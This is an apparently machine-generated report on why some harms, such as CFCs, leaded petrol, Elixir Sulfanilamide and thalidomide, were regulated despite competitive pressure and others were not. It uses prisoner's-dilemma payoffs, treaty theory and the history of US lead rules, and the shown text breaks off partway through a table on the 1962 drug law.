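# Which kinds of harm have led to regulation despite competition

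## What competitive pressure is and when a rule has overcome it

Competitive pressure is what a firm or state expects to lose by giving up a technology while its rivals keep it. Because of this pressure, firms and states often keep using technologies they know are harmful. Some harmful technologies have come under control anyway. The usual example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans that thin the ozone layer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95 percent. Greenhouse gases are the usual counterexample. In 2025, the most common kind of carbon-pricing scheme covered only about 23 percent of world emissions, according to *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026).

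The kind of harm may explain the difference. People may be quicker to regulate a harm that is visible, that affects a few people or happens all at once, and that causes physical injury and not just financial loss. Alternatively, the kind of harm may matter little, and the outcome may depend on how much the harm costs to stop, how useful the technology is and whether rivals can check on one another. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how strong the competitive pressure was in each case and what would count as overcoming it.

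In this report, restraint means not developing, selling or using a technology when one could, whether or not a law requires it. Regulation means binding limits on a technology, set by a state or by a treaty between states.

### Where the pressure comes from

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, whose brain was injured by a hockey stick. *Newsweek* asked why professional players still didn't wear helmets. Vanity was part of the reason, but many players also believed that a helmet would slow them down and put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that it was foolish to go without one, but said, "But I don't—because the other guys don't." He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favor the rule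 when they vote in secret.

Firms face competitive pressure to keep using harmful methods that are cheap. A company that gives one up pays more to make its product, and then either loses sales to competitors that still use it or moves production to a place where the law still allows it. Economists call this relocation leakage, and for climate policy they express it as a rate. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions abroad rise by 14 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 14 percent.

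Estimates of the leakage rate vary widely. Across 25 modelling studies, Chen and colleagues found an average of 27 percent, with results from about −8 to 90 percent. (A negative rate means that emissions abroad fall too, for example because cleaner technology spreads.) An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, used trade records from 49 countries between 2000 and 2020 and found lower rates, with a median of about 3 percent and an average of 14 percent. Rates were much higher in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. The review *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* found that past rules harmed trade, jobs and plant location in some polluting industries in the short run, but that these effects were small compared with general trends in production. ProMarket's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing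 Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026) describes the evidence that strict rules drive industry abroad as mixed.

So firms and ministers may well overestimate the pressure. But it still matters because they act on the loss they expect, even if the real one would be smaller. Economists can also measure the effects only of rules that governments were willing to adopt, often with exemptions or subsidies for the industries most exposed to foreign competition. Small losses under mild rules are therefore weak evidence of how large the losses would be under strict ones.

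States can compete for military as well as economic advantage. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* defines a security dilemma as a situation in which policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. A state that gives up a weapon therefore has to worry about what its neighbors will do with theirs. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from antiquity onward and concluded that a weapon's military value matters more than anything else in deciding whether states want to limit it. They add that states need arms control most during intense rivalry or war, when they trust each other least. Inspections could help, but an inspector who can confirm that a weapon is absent may also learn where a country is vulnerable.

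A parliament can bind every firm in its territory at once, and courts will enforce a lawful contract between two companies, but no such authority stands above governments. According to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, agreements between states must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to stay in and comply. Commercial pressure is thus easiest to deal with when all the competitors are under one government, and it becomes an international problem when some are not.

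### The prisoner's dilemma, with numbers

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Each participant does better without restraint, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had shown restraint.

In this example, five countries each choose whether to restrain themselves. Each time a country does so, it loses 10 and all five countries, including that one, gain 4. The table shows how one country fares depending on how many of the other four restrain themselves.

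| Others who restrain themselves | This country restrains itself | This country does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

The right-hand column is always higher by 6, because a country that restrains itself gives up 10 and gets back 4 from its own restraint. A country that restrains itself alone gets −6, while one that carries on when the other four restrain themselves gets 16. Each government, reasoning separately, will carry on, so all five get 0 when they could each have had 10.

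A voluntary treaty helps, but only three of the five countries join it. If two countries restrain themselves, each loses 2, but if three do, each gains 2 even if the other two do nothing. Schelling used *k* for the size of the smallest group that gains from its own restraint, which is three here. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, showed that in a model of this form a voluntary treaty stops growing at that size. No member leaves, because the other two would then be better off giving up their restraint, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 2. Neither outsider joins, because it would get 6 instead of the 12 it gets by staying out.

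Barrett argues that if the five countries threatened to abandon the treaty whenever one of them cheated, the threat would not be credible. If one country cheated, the other four would each still earn 6 by carrying on with the treaty and nothing by abandoning it, so they would want to forgive the cheat, and the cheat would know this.

Suppose instead that each act of restraint is worth only 2.1 to each country. Four countries would then lose by restraining themselves, so the treaty needs all five. All five will stay, but each gains only half a unit. Barrett finds that many countries can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it. His model treats all countries as identical, which they are not. Real treaties can also change the payoffs, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out, and costs can fall as more countries take part.

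If one of the five countries suffers more from the harm than the rest do, its own restraint might be worth 12 to it instead of 4. It still loses 10 by restraining itself, so restraint leaves it 2 better off, however many of the others join in. This country needs no treaty to make it stop, but the other four still face the dilemma.

The gain from acting alone is what a state or firm gains, net of cost, by restraining itself even if nobody else does. It was −6 in the original example and is +2 for the worse-hit country. A lower cost can also make it positive. If someone invents a substitute that does most of the same job without the harm, and the cost of stopping drops from 10 to 3, all five countries gain by acting alone. Sunstein and Barrett both think rich countries were in something like this position over CFCs.

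Not everyone accepts that the dilemma describes the failures. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger have argued that climate policy is mainly a fight over who wins and who loses from it. They reasoned that if fear of free riders were the obstacle, governments would match each other's efforts and do nothing without a treaty, and that the record shows neither. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that the standard models predict neither of those things, so the test cannot settle the matter. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) responded in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic. The table above, for example, includes a three-country treaty with two outsiders who match nobody. But their reply doesn't supply the missing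 evidence of free-riding. The original complaint is still a useful warning that a government may fail to act for reasons other than competitive pressure, such as a strong industry at home.

### Scoring a harm

**Visibility** is how readily people can notice a harm, measure it and trace it to its cause. The score depends on whether ordinary people would notice the harm without instruments, whether anyone has measured it reliably, and whether investigators can say what caused it. Visibility is high if all three answers are clearly yes, low if none of them is, and medium otherwise. Smoke from a neighbor's bonfire is highly visible, but radon, a colorless, odorless radioactive gas that seeps into cellars, is not unless someone has a detector.

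**Concentration** is how far a harm falls on a few identifiable people or within a short time. It is high when it is clear that someone could list most of the victims by name or that most of the damage happened within days. A burst water main that floods six houses overnight is concentrated, while a slow leak that adds a few pennies to every water bill in the city is not, even if the total damage is the same.

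**Physicality** is how much of a harm is injury, illness or death, rather than lost money, rights or opportunities. A broken leg from a collapsing ladder is a physical harm, while losing money to a shop that never delivers the ladder is a non-physical one. Cases with comparable amounts of both score medium.

Two precautions matter more than the exact cut-offs. The score should reflect what people knew when they were arguing over the rule, because nearly every harm looks visible in hindsight. It should also ignore how angry the public became, because that anger is part of what the features are supposed to explain, and including it would make the explanation circular.

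High scores on the three features do not remove competitive pressure. Green's injury was about as visible, concentrated and physical as a harm can be. His teammate Don Awrey saw him and announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said. But Schelling notes that Boston television viewers knew Awrey did not wear one. The injury had not changed what a player expected to lose by wearing a helmet when others did not. Such an injury can plausibly change how many players would vote for a rule that covers everyone, and if the three features matter, this is probably the main way they do.

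### What counts as success

A rule has succeeded if it passes three tests.

1. A state, or a group of states by treaty, adopted a binding rule.
2. The competitors changed what they did.
3. The change lasted, including after breaking the rule became tempting again.

Scharre and Lamberth likewise count arms control as successful only when it restrains what states develop, produce, deploy or use, so signing an agreement is not enough. They allow for some violations, since few agreements have none, and note that some agreements worked for a while and then collapsed when technology or politics changed. A case can therefore pass the first two tests and fail on durability. It can also fail the first and pass the others, because rivals sometimes hold back by tacit understanding, without a formal rule.

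A rule can pass all three tests without having overcome any competitive pressure. Suppose the worse-hit country in the example signs a treaty to restrain itself and complies for fifty years. It would have shown the same restraint without the treaty.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is about this problem. Other scholars had noticed that states mostly obey their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, finds that it makes no more mistakes and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces, and states may likewise choose to write undemanding treaties.

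Their remedy was to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties are harder to sustain. In their model of two states with tariffs of 100 percent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but no treaty that cuts them by more than about 37 percent survives, even if the retaliation never ends.

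A rule has overcome competitive pressure if it held firms or states to something they would otherwise have abandoned for fear of their rivals. Other rules arrived when the pressure was already weak, because a substitute had become cheap or because the main players gained from acting even if others didn't act. These rules can still be worth having, since they may bring in stragglers and stop the harmful activity from moving elsewhere, but they provide little evidence about whether a visible or bloody harm can lead to regulation despite strong competition. A single rule can also overcome the pressure on some countries while covering others that would have stopped anyway.

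Judging whether a rule has overcome competitive pressure means estimating what would have happened without it, and such estimates are disputed even for the Montreal Protocol, the best-studied treaty. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the CFC cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with countries acting separately. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that a related study by the same economists relied on largely imputed emission data, and that its central result did not hold in the figures countries had reported to the United Nations. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* compared emissions under the treaty with the path countries were already following on their own, and concluded that the treaty did make a difference.

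Most cases have no such estimates. The next best evidence is what the competitors did before the rule bound them. If several large firms or states had already stopped at their own expense, without waiting for their rivals, the pressure on them was probably weak. If they wanted a rule but refused to move until it covered their rivals, as the hockey players did, the pressure was probably strong.

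## How visible a harm is, and the long removal of lead from petrol

Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and the last country to allow it in cars stopped in 2021. The lead prevented knock, which happens when the fuel in an engine ignites too early. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol (gasoline, in the United States) would stop knock, at a cost of a penny a gallon.

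The harm from leaded petrol became visible in stages, decades apart, so it is a good case for studying how much visibility matters. People can notice a harm, measure it or trace it to its cause without doing the other two. For example, a parent can notice that a child is having fits without knowing why, and a chemist can measure the lead in city air without knowing whether it makes anyone ill.

### The deaths of 1924

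Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several scientists warned GM about the additive before it went on sale. Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that the US Public Health Service asked in 1922 whether the additive might endanger the public. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken."

In October 1924, workers making the lead additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within about a week. Newspapers around the world put the story on their front pages, and some printed pictures of workers in straitjackets. Men at a DuPont plant making the same compound called their plant "the house of butterflies" because of the insects they imagined. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, count at least 11 deaths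 at three plants, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

This harm was highly visible, concentrated and physical, and officials acted quickly. New Jersey shut down the refinery, and New Jersey, New York City and Philadelphia banned sales of leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Public Health Service held a conference in Washington. Afterward the Ethyl Corporation, which GM, DuPont and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales until a committee of medical experts could report.

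The committee had about seven months. It studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers, and found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious signs of lead poisoning. To estimate how much lead the general public would breathe, it relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. Kovarik considers this a clear mistake, since lead would build up that way only while an engine was fairly new. When independent researchers measured lead in city streets in the 1960s, they found far more than the committee had estimated.

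In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might change that conclusion, and urged the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed. The Public Health Service recommended a maximum dose of the additive, Ethyl agreed to it, and the pressure for a binding rule went away. The government never did the follow-up research, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and GM paid for all the studies of the additive.

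So a harm that scored high on all three features led to bans that didn't last, most likely because the deaths drew attention to a different harm from the one that mattered most. The dead men had breathed concentrated vapor, some while shoveling half-molten lead out of open reactors, and the companies could prevent that by changing the factory. The doctors at the conference were more worried that traffic would spread small amounts of lead through every city, and nobody could identify a victim of that. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, accepted that a company might control conditions in a factory, "but how can you control the whole country?" Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public became aware of the danger.

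Money also mattered, as Midgley had calculated in 1923 that the lead additive could earn about $36 million a year. Blends of petrol with alcohol or benzene also prevented knock, and some companies already sold them, but lead was cheaper and more profitable. Midgley had praised alcohol fuels in 1921, but by 1925 he was telling chemists that no known material besides lead would do the job.

Sellers of other fuels had a commercial reason to tell motorists about the danger. In 1936, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticizing leaded petrol and described the fuel as entirely safe. The order prevented a form of competition that might have made the harm more visible.

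### Measuring what had looked natural

Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, did more than any other scientist to defend leaded petrol. He argued that people had always had lead in their bodies and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults. He found lead in factory workers who never handled the additive, and took this to mean that some lead was normal. When critics objected that these men breathed the same factory air, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too, as well as in their food and utensils.

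Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem while trying to date the Earth from the lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays. Lead from the air, the water, his clothes and even his hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had learned to keep it out, he saw that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe, one of the paper's reviewers, thought it badly wrong and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but later samples of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed his findings.

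Kehoe's argument rested on the claim that the lead in modern bodies was natural. Patterson had shown that it was not, but he had measured exposure, not illness. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, therefore had trouble using his work when it began drafting limits on lead in petrol. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that they thought Patterson was probably right but couldn't use his results to estimate the harm a given amount of lead in petrol would do. They also feared that the industry would discredit him in court and so defeat the rule. They built their case on other studies instead, especially of lead in the dust and dirt where children played.

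### Tracing the lead from exhaust to blood

The best evidence on the cause came from the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a government survey that ran from 1976 to 1980. It sampled households in several stages to represent American civilians aged six months to 74 years living outside institutions. The survey covered 27,801 people, according to LEAD Action News, and 9,933 of them had their blood tested for lead.

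CDC, the federal public-health agency, published the preliminary results in *Blood-Lead Levels in U.S. Population*. Average blood lead fell from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per deciliter in four years, or 36.7 percent. It fell in both sexes and in every race and age group. The survey tested different people over time, so the drop could have come from the order in which it reached them. The agency concluded that season, region, income, city or country living, laboratory error and chance did not explain the result. Joseph Annest of the National Center for Health Statistics and his colleagues published the full analysis in 1983 and found a fall of about the same size.

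The use of lead in petrol fell over the same four years, but that alone proves little, since many unrelated things decline together. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, point out that blood lead also rose in summer, when people burned more petrol. They estimated that petrol had supplied about half the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s. In a more direct test, researchers arranged for Turin's petrol to contain lead from Broken Hill in Australia, which has a distinctive mix of isotopes (variants of an element with different weights). After 1979 that signature weakened by 30 percent in residents' blood, which suggests that petrol accounted for roughly that share of their lead.

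These studies were possible only because the amount of lead in petrol changed. While nearly everyone was breathing it, researchers had no unexposed group to compare with. Bridbord and Hanson similarly argue that scientists could not have identified the effects of small doses before the phase-out, because virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. Some of the evidence for strict rules therefore existed only because weaker rules had come first.

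Even with this evidence, nobody could name a victim. An Ethyl executive said that in more than 60 years no one had found anyone whose health had identifiably suffered from lead in the general atmosphere. In an interview for EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), Bernard Goldstein, the EPA's head of research, replied that this avoided the issue. A poisoned child had usually taken in lead from paint, food and water as well, so a doctor couldn't blame petrol alone, but the child would have been less sick without it. Investigators could trace the harm to petrol across the population but not in any one person. The harm also had no striking picture like the later images of the Antarctic ozone hole, and the nearest equivalent was a graph of two lines falling together.

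The table scores the visibility of each harm by what people knew at the time.

| Harm | Noticed without instruments | Reliably measured | Traced to its cause | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned refinery workers, 1924 | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Lead from exhaust, 1926 | No | No | No | Low |
| Lead from exhaust, 1973 | No | Disputed | Disputed | Low |
| Lead from exhaust, 1985 | No | Yes | Yes | Medium |

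The EPA adopted its first health limits on lead in petrol in 1973, before the survey began, and its strictest ones in 1985. If visibility were the main cause of regulation, the strictest limits would have come in the 1920s, when the harm was most visible.

### Smog, converters and the Ethyl case

The 1973 rule came about partly because Americans were worried about smog, another harm from cars and one that anyone could see. Public pressure over dirty air led to the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required cuts of 90 percent in three pollutants from cars: carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. Carmakers chose to meet the limits with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns these gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the converter's platinum surfaces, so cars with converters, which began to appear in the 1975 model year, needed unleaded petrol. The EPA would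 have had to make sure that filling stations sold it even if lead had been harmless to people.

The agency also had a second motive, which the law treated separately. The Clean Air Act let it restrict a fuel additive if the exhaust would either endanger health or damage pollution-control equipment. Congress had lead in mind when it wrote the health clause. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011), one congressman assured another during the debate that the clause would for the first time let the government order lead out of petrol.

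The EPA required unleaded petrol for new cars because lead damaged their emission-control equipment. In December 1973 it used the health ground to limit the lead in each refinery's petrol as a whole, with the average to fall from 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 by 1979. The second rule was much harder to get. The federal health department opposed it, and its secretary wrote that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Many public-health scientists thought that old lead paint was the real danger to children and that a focus on petrol would distract from it. The Arab oil embargo had just made fuel scarce, and senior officials told Bridbord and Hanson that removing lead was politically impossible. The EPA issued the rule after an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, won a court order giving it 30 days to decide.

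Opponents said the health rule was unnecessary because lead would disappear anyway as people replaced their old cars. The EPA answered that this would take too long, and that someone might invent an engine that met the smog limits on leaded fuel.

Ethyl sued and initially won. In December 1974 a panel of three judges set the rule aside. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the judges held that before the EPA could act, it had to show that lead from cars added a measurable amount to people's bodies, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a large part of the population.

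The full court threw out that decision in March 1975 and reheard the case. A year later it upheld the rule, though Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) notes that the vote was close. The law let the EPA restrict additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the majority held that this wording was precautionary and did not require proof that anyone had already been harmed. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The ruling made the visibility of a harm less important, because the agency could now act on an uncertain risk.

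Concern about smog, which led to catalytic converters, seems to account for most of the fall in petrol lead in the United States, while concern about lead itself made the change faster and more complete. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, report that limits on refineries accounted for about 36 percent of the fall between 1979 and 1988. The rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that ran on unleaded fuel. Together, the two achieved by 1981 what the change of cars alone would not have achieved until about 1987.

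### Costs and benefits in 1985

By the early 1980s lead in petrol was falling more slowly than the EPA had expected. Leaded petrol was cheaper at the pump, and a 1983 survey found that 15.5 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded were running on leaded, which destroyed their catalytic converters. In March 1985 the agency ordered the limit for leaded petrol cut from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5 that July and 0.1 from January 1986. Schwartz and colleagues wrote the supporting analysis. Their estimates for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars, assume that the rule would stop 80 percent of the misuse of leaded fuel.

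| Category | 1986 estimate |
|---|---|
| Children's health | 600 |
| Less pollution other than lead | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Lower blood pressure in men | 5,897 |
| Cost to refineries | −608 |
| Net benefit without blood pressure | 1,316 |
| Net benefit with blood pressure | 7,213 |

The figure for children rests on an estimate that the rule would bring the blood lead of 172,000 children below 25 micrograms per deciliter in 1986, the level at which doctors were supposed to follow up. The analysis counted savings of about $3,500 per child, with $900 in medical care and an average of $2,600 in extra teaching. It put no value on permanent damage that treatment and teaching would not repair.

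The blood-pressure figure is much larger and much less certain. Most of it comes from valuing an estimated 5,000 avoided deaths among white men aged 40 to 59 at $1 million each. The studies behind it were so new that the EPA did not rely on them, and Goldstein still thought it unproven that lead caused high blood pressure.

The savings on maintenance and fuel alone, about $1.1 billion, exceeded the $608 million cost to refineries. On these figures, the country would have gained even if lead had been harmless. Motorists were slow to notice the savings because leaded petrol cost about seven cents a gallon less, while the bills for extra spark plugs and exhaust systems came later. The United States therefore gained from removing lead regardless of what other countries did. Most of the benefits went to its own drivers and people living near its roads, so this case provides little evidence about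 whether a visible harm can overcome competition between states. The competitive pressure was among refineries, which would have lost sales by giving up cheap lead while others kept it.

Economists later tried to put a monetary value on lead's effect on children's intelligence. According to Resources, a magazine from the research institute Resources for the Future, two widely cited studies from the 1990s led the EPA to assume that a 1 percent rise in IQ raises lifetime earnings by about 1.8 to 2.3 percent. Newer research suggested a smaller effect. One study found a gain of 0.6 percent in hourly wages for 30-year-old men, and another found 0.6 to 1.4 percent for men in general.

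An earlier calculation put the gain from all reductions in lead exposure between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s at $110–320 billion for the children born in each year. Using the second of the newer studies lowers the range to $70–150 billion, which is still large compared with the cost of removing lead from petrol and paint. The new range may be too low because it leaves out any effect of lead on self-control, concentration or crime.

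### Lead trading and the refiners who changed sides

The 1985 rule followed a dispute over whether to regulate lead at all. In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead limits, and most observers expected the review to weaken them. Many refiners had opposed regulation of lead since the 1920s. But in October 1982 the EPA tightened the limits, and some of the larger refiners supported the change.

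Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, gives two reasons. The public was strongly against deregulation, and some refiners had already paid for equipment that raised octane (a fuel's resistance to knock) without lead, money they couldn't get back. If the limits disappeared, rivals without the equipment could go back to cheap lead and undercut them, so competition now gave these firms a reason to support regulation. They also wanted an end to the looser limits for small refineries, which by the EPA's definition made up about 60 percent of all refineries. The older limits allowed the smallest refineries an average of 2.65 grams of lead per gallon, while large ones had to reach 0.8 and then 0.5.

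Trading made the stricter rule acceptable to the administration. From late 1982, refineries could meet the limit as a group. If the limit was 1.1 grams per gallon, one refinery could make a million gallons at 1.3 grams by paying another to make a million gallons at 0.9. The first would use 200,000 grams more than the limit allowed and the second 200,000 grams less, so the total would stay the same. Refineries that could replace lead cheaply did more of the replacing. Small refineries had more time to adjust because they could buy the allowance that large refineries didn't use.

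In 1985 the EPA also let refineries save unused lead allowances to use in 1986 and 1987, when the limit would be much lower. Refineries saved 10.6 billion grams, more than the agency's highest forecast of 9.1 billion. Newell and Rogers cite estimates that trading and saving each cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. The share of lead that was traded rose from about 7 percent in late 1983 to more than half by mid-1987.

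The system was also harder to police than a fixed limit. Large filling stations found they could add alcohol to leaded petrol, which lowered the average lead content and gave them allowances to sell. By early 1986, about 600 of these blenders were reporting trades, compared with some 250 ordinary refineries, and their reports were full of errors. The EPA had to process many of the reports by hand, and some firms could sell invalid allowances and go out of business before anyone caught them.

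The small refineries and the makers of lead additives opposed the tighter rules to the end. But the limits applied to every refinery and importer that sold petrol in the country, so refiners could not have avoided them by moving production abroad. Trading ended after 1987, the limit of 0.1 grams stayed, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in January 1996. The rule therefore meets all three tests of success: it was binding, refiners changed what they did, and the change lasted. For most refiners it also overcame competitive pressure, since lead remained the cheapest way to raise octane.

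### The rest of the world

Other countries removed lead for different reasons. According to EPA Journal, the Soviet Union banned leaded petrol in its largest cities in 1959 to save lead for military use. By 1985 more than 90 percent of Japan's petrol was unleaded. Australia mainly wanted to use catalytic converters. West Germany cut its limit on lead in petrol on its own in 1976, while Britain resisted restrictions because it thought lead saved fuel. In 1983 a royal commission told the British government that the gap between ordinary blood-lead levels and levels known to be harmful was too small. Britain then asked the European Community to introduce lead-free petrol by 1990. Mexico and Israel put off the change because of its cost.

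Poorer countries used leaded petrol for much longer, even though scientists had by then measured the harm and traced its source. The World Bank recommended a worldwide phase-out in 1996 and estimated that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching. In 2001, 25 countries in sub-Saharan Africa agreed to a plan to remove lead from their petrol. Needleman and Gee report that nearly all countries had done so by 2012. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

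Lead from petrol remains in city soil after the fuel is withdrawn. According to Georgia Tech's *lead reductions*, blood lead in the United States and Canada kept falling for years after the phase-out because bones store lead and release it slowly.

Leaded fuel for small piston-engine planes is still on sale in the United States in 2026. The most common type contains up to about two grams of lead per gallon, nearly as much as the average American petrol of 1973. Many of these engines need high-octane fuel, and regulators have to be sure that a new fuel won't make them fail in the air. The EPA formally concluded in October 2023 that lead from these aircraft endangers public health. But a 2024 law requires American airports that sold the fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, or until they offer an approved unleaded replacement that works in nearly all such planes.

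## Who is hurt, how suddenly, and who pays, in medicines, asbestos and tobacco

Millions of people breathed lead from car exhaust, but most had too little at stake to spend years campaigning about it. The few companies that sold the lead additive had much to lose and defended it for sixty years. The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

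Suppose a safety rule would cost five manufacturers $20 million each and be worth $2 to each of 100 million customers. The customers would gain $200 million in total and the manufacturers would lose $100 million, so the country would be better off. Suppose a $1 million campaign could decide the matter either way. Any one manufacturer would gain by paying for the whole campaign itself, but a customer who did the same would spend $1 million to gain $2. The customers could split the cost at a cent each, but each would get the $2 whether or not they paid, so most wouldn't bother. Olson thought large groups organize mainly when they can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as a trade union's legal help.

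Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, objected that a campaign often costs the same however many people it would benefit, so a larger group is more likely to include a few people who care enough to pay for it. Victims' groups often start this way, with a bereaved parent or spouse. But these people have to know that they have been harmed and what harmed them.

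In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted rules into four types by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many.

| Type of politics | Benefits | Costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Spread | Spread | The 1890 US law against monopolies and price-fixing |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | The 1935 US law on union rights, which set unions against employers |
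| Client | Concentrated | Spread | US airline regulation until 1978, which shielded airlines from new rivals while passengers paid higher fares |
| Entrepreneurial | Spread | Concentrated | The 1966 US law on car safety |

The main benefit of a safety rule is the harm it prevents, so when that harm falls on a few identifiable people, they have a strong reason to fight for the rule. Concentration can also hinder regulation, because when the cost of a rule falls on a few producers, they have a strong reason to fight against it.

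Most rules on health and safety are entrepreneurial, and Wilson thought they usually needed someone to act on the public's behalf, often helped by a scandal. In 1966 that person was Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had written a book about dangerous cars. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologize before a Senate committee. The car safety law passed that September.

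### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that could cure bacterial infections. In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company's laboratory checked the product's appearance, taste and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. No law required a toxicity test. By September the company had shipped 240 gallons, and in October doctors reported the first deaths. The product killed 71 adults and 34 children.

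The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to seize a drug for being dangerous. It could act only because the label called the liquid an elixir, a word reserved for medicines containing alcohol. The seizures may have saved as many as 4,000 lives.

Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 drug law for five years. The FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 law, lists what reformers wanted, including food standards, factory inspections, control of advertising and a ban on false claims for medicines. By 1937 reformers had settled most of the arguments, but the bill had stalled (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the law on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the first reports.

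The deaths revived a stalled bill and led to a new provision aimed at the harm that had just occurred. The provision was also fairly cheap because it took no profitable product off the market, and it applied to every company that launched a new drug. Some companies already tested new drugs at their own expense, so the competitive pressure on them was probably weak. The law mainly forced the others to do the same.

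### Thalidomide, 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for nausea. In November 1961 doctors linked it to a sudden rise in babies born with severely shortened or missing limbs, and the company withdrew it. Worldwide it harmed about 10,000 babies, many of whom died soon after birth.

Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the American company, Richardson-Merrell, that its application was incomplete. At first she was worried about nerve damage in adults. Meanwhile, the company had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research. The FDA counted 17 affected babies in the United States, including some whose mothers had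 obtained the drug abroad, and later researchers have argued that there were more.

Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much. By June 1962 other senators had greatly weakened his bill. In July the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. Both houses then unanimously passed a stronger bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

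The table compares the main provisions with the harm that prompted them.

| Provision of the 1962 law | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|
| Companies must prove that a drug works | Probably not, since thalidomide did work as a sedative |
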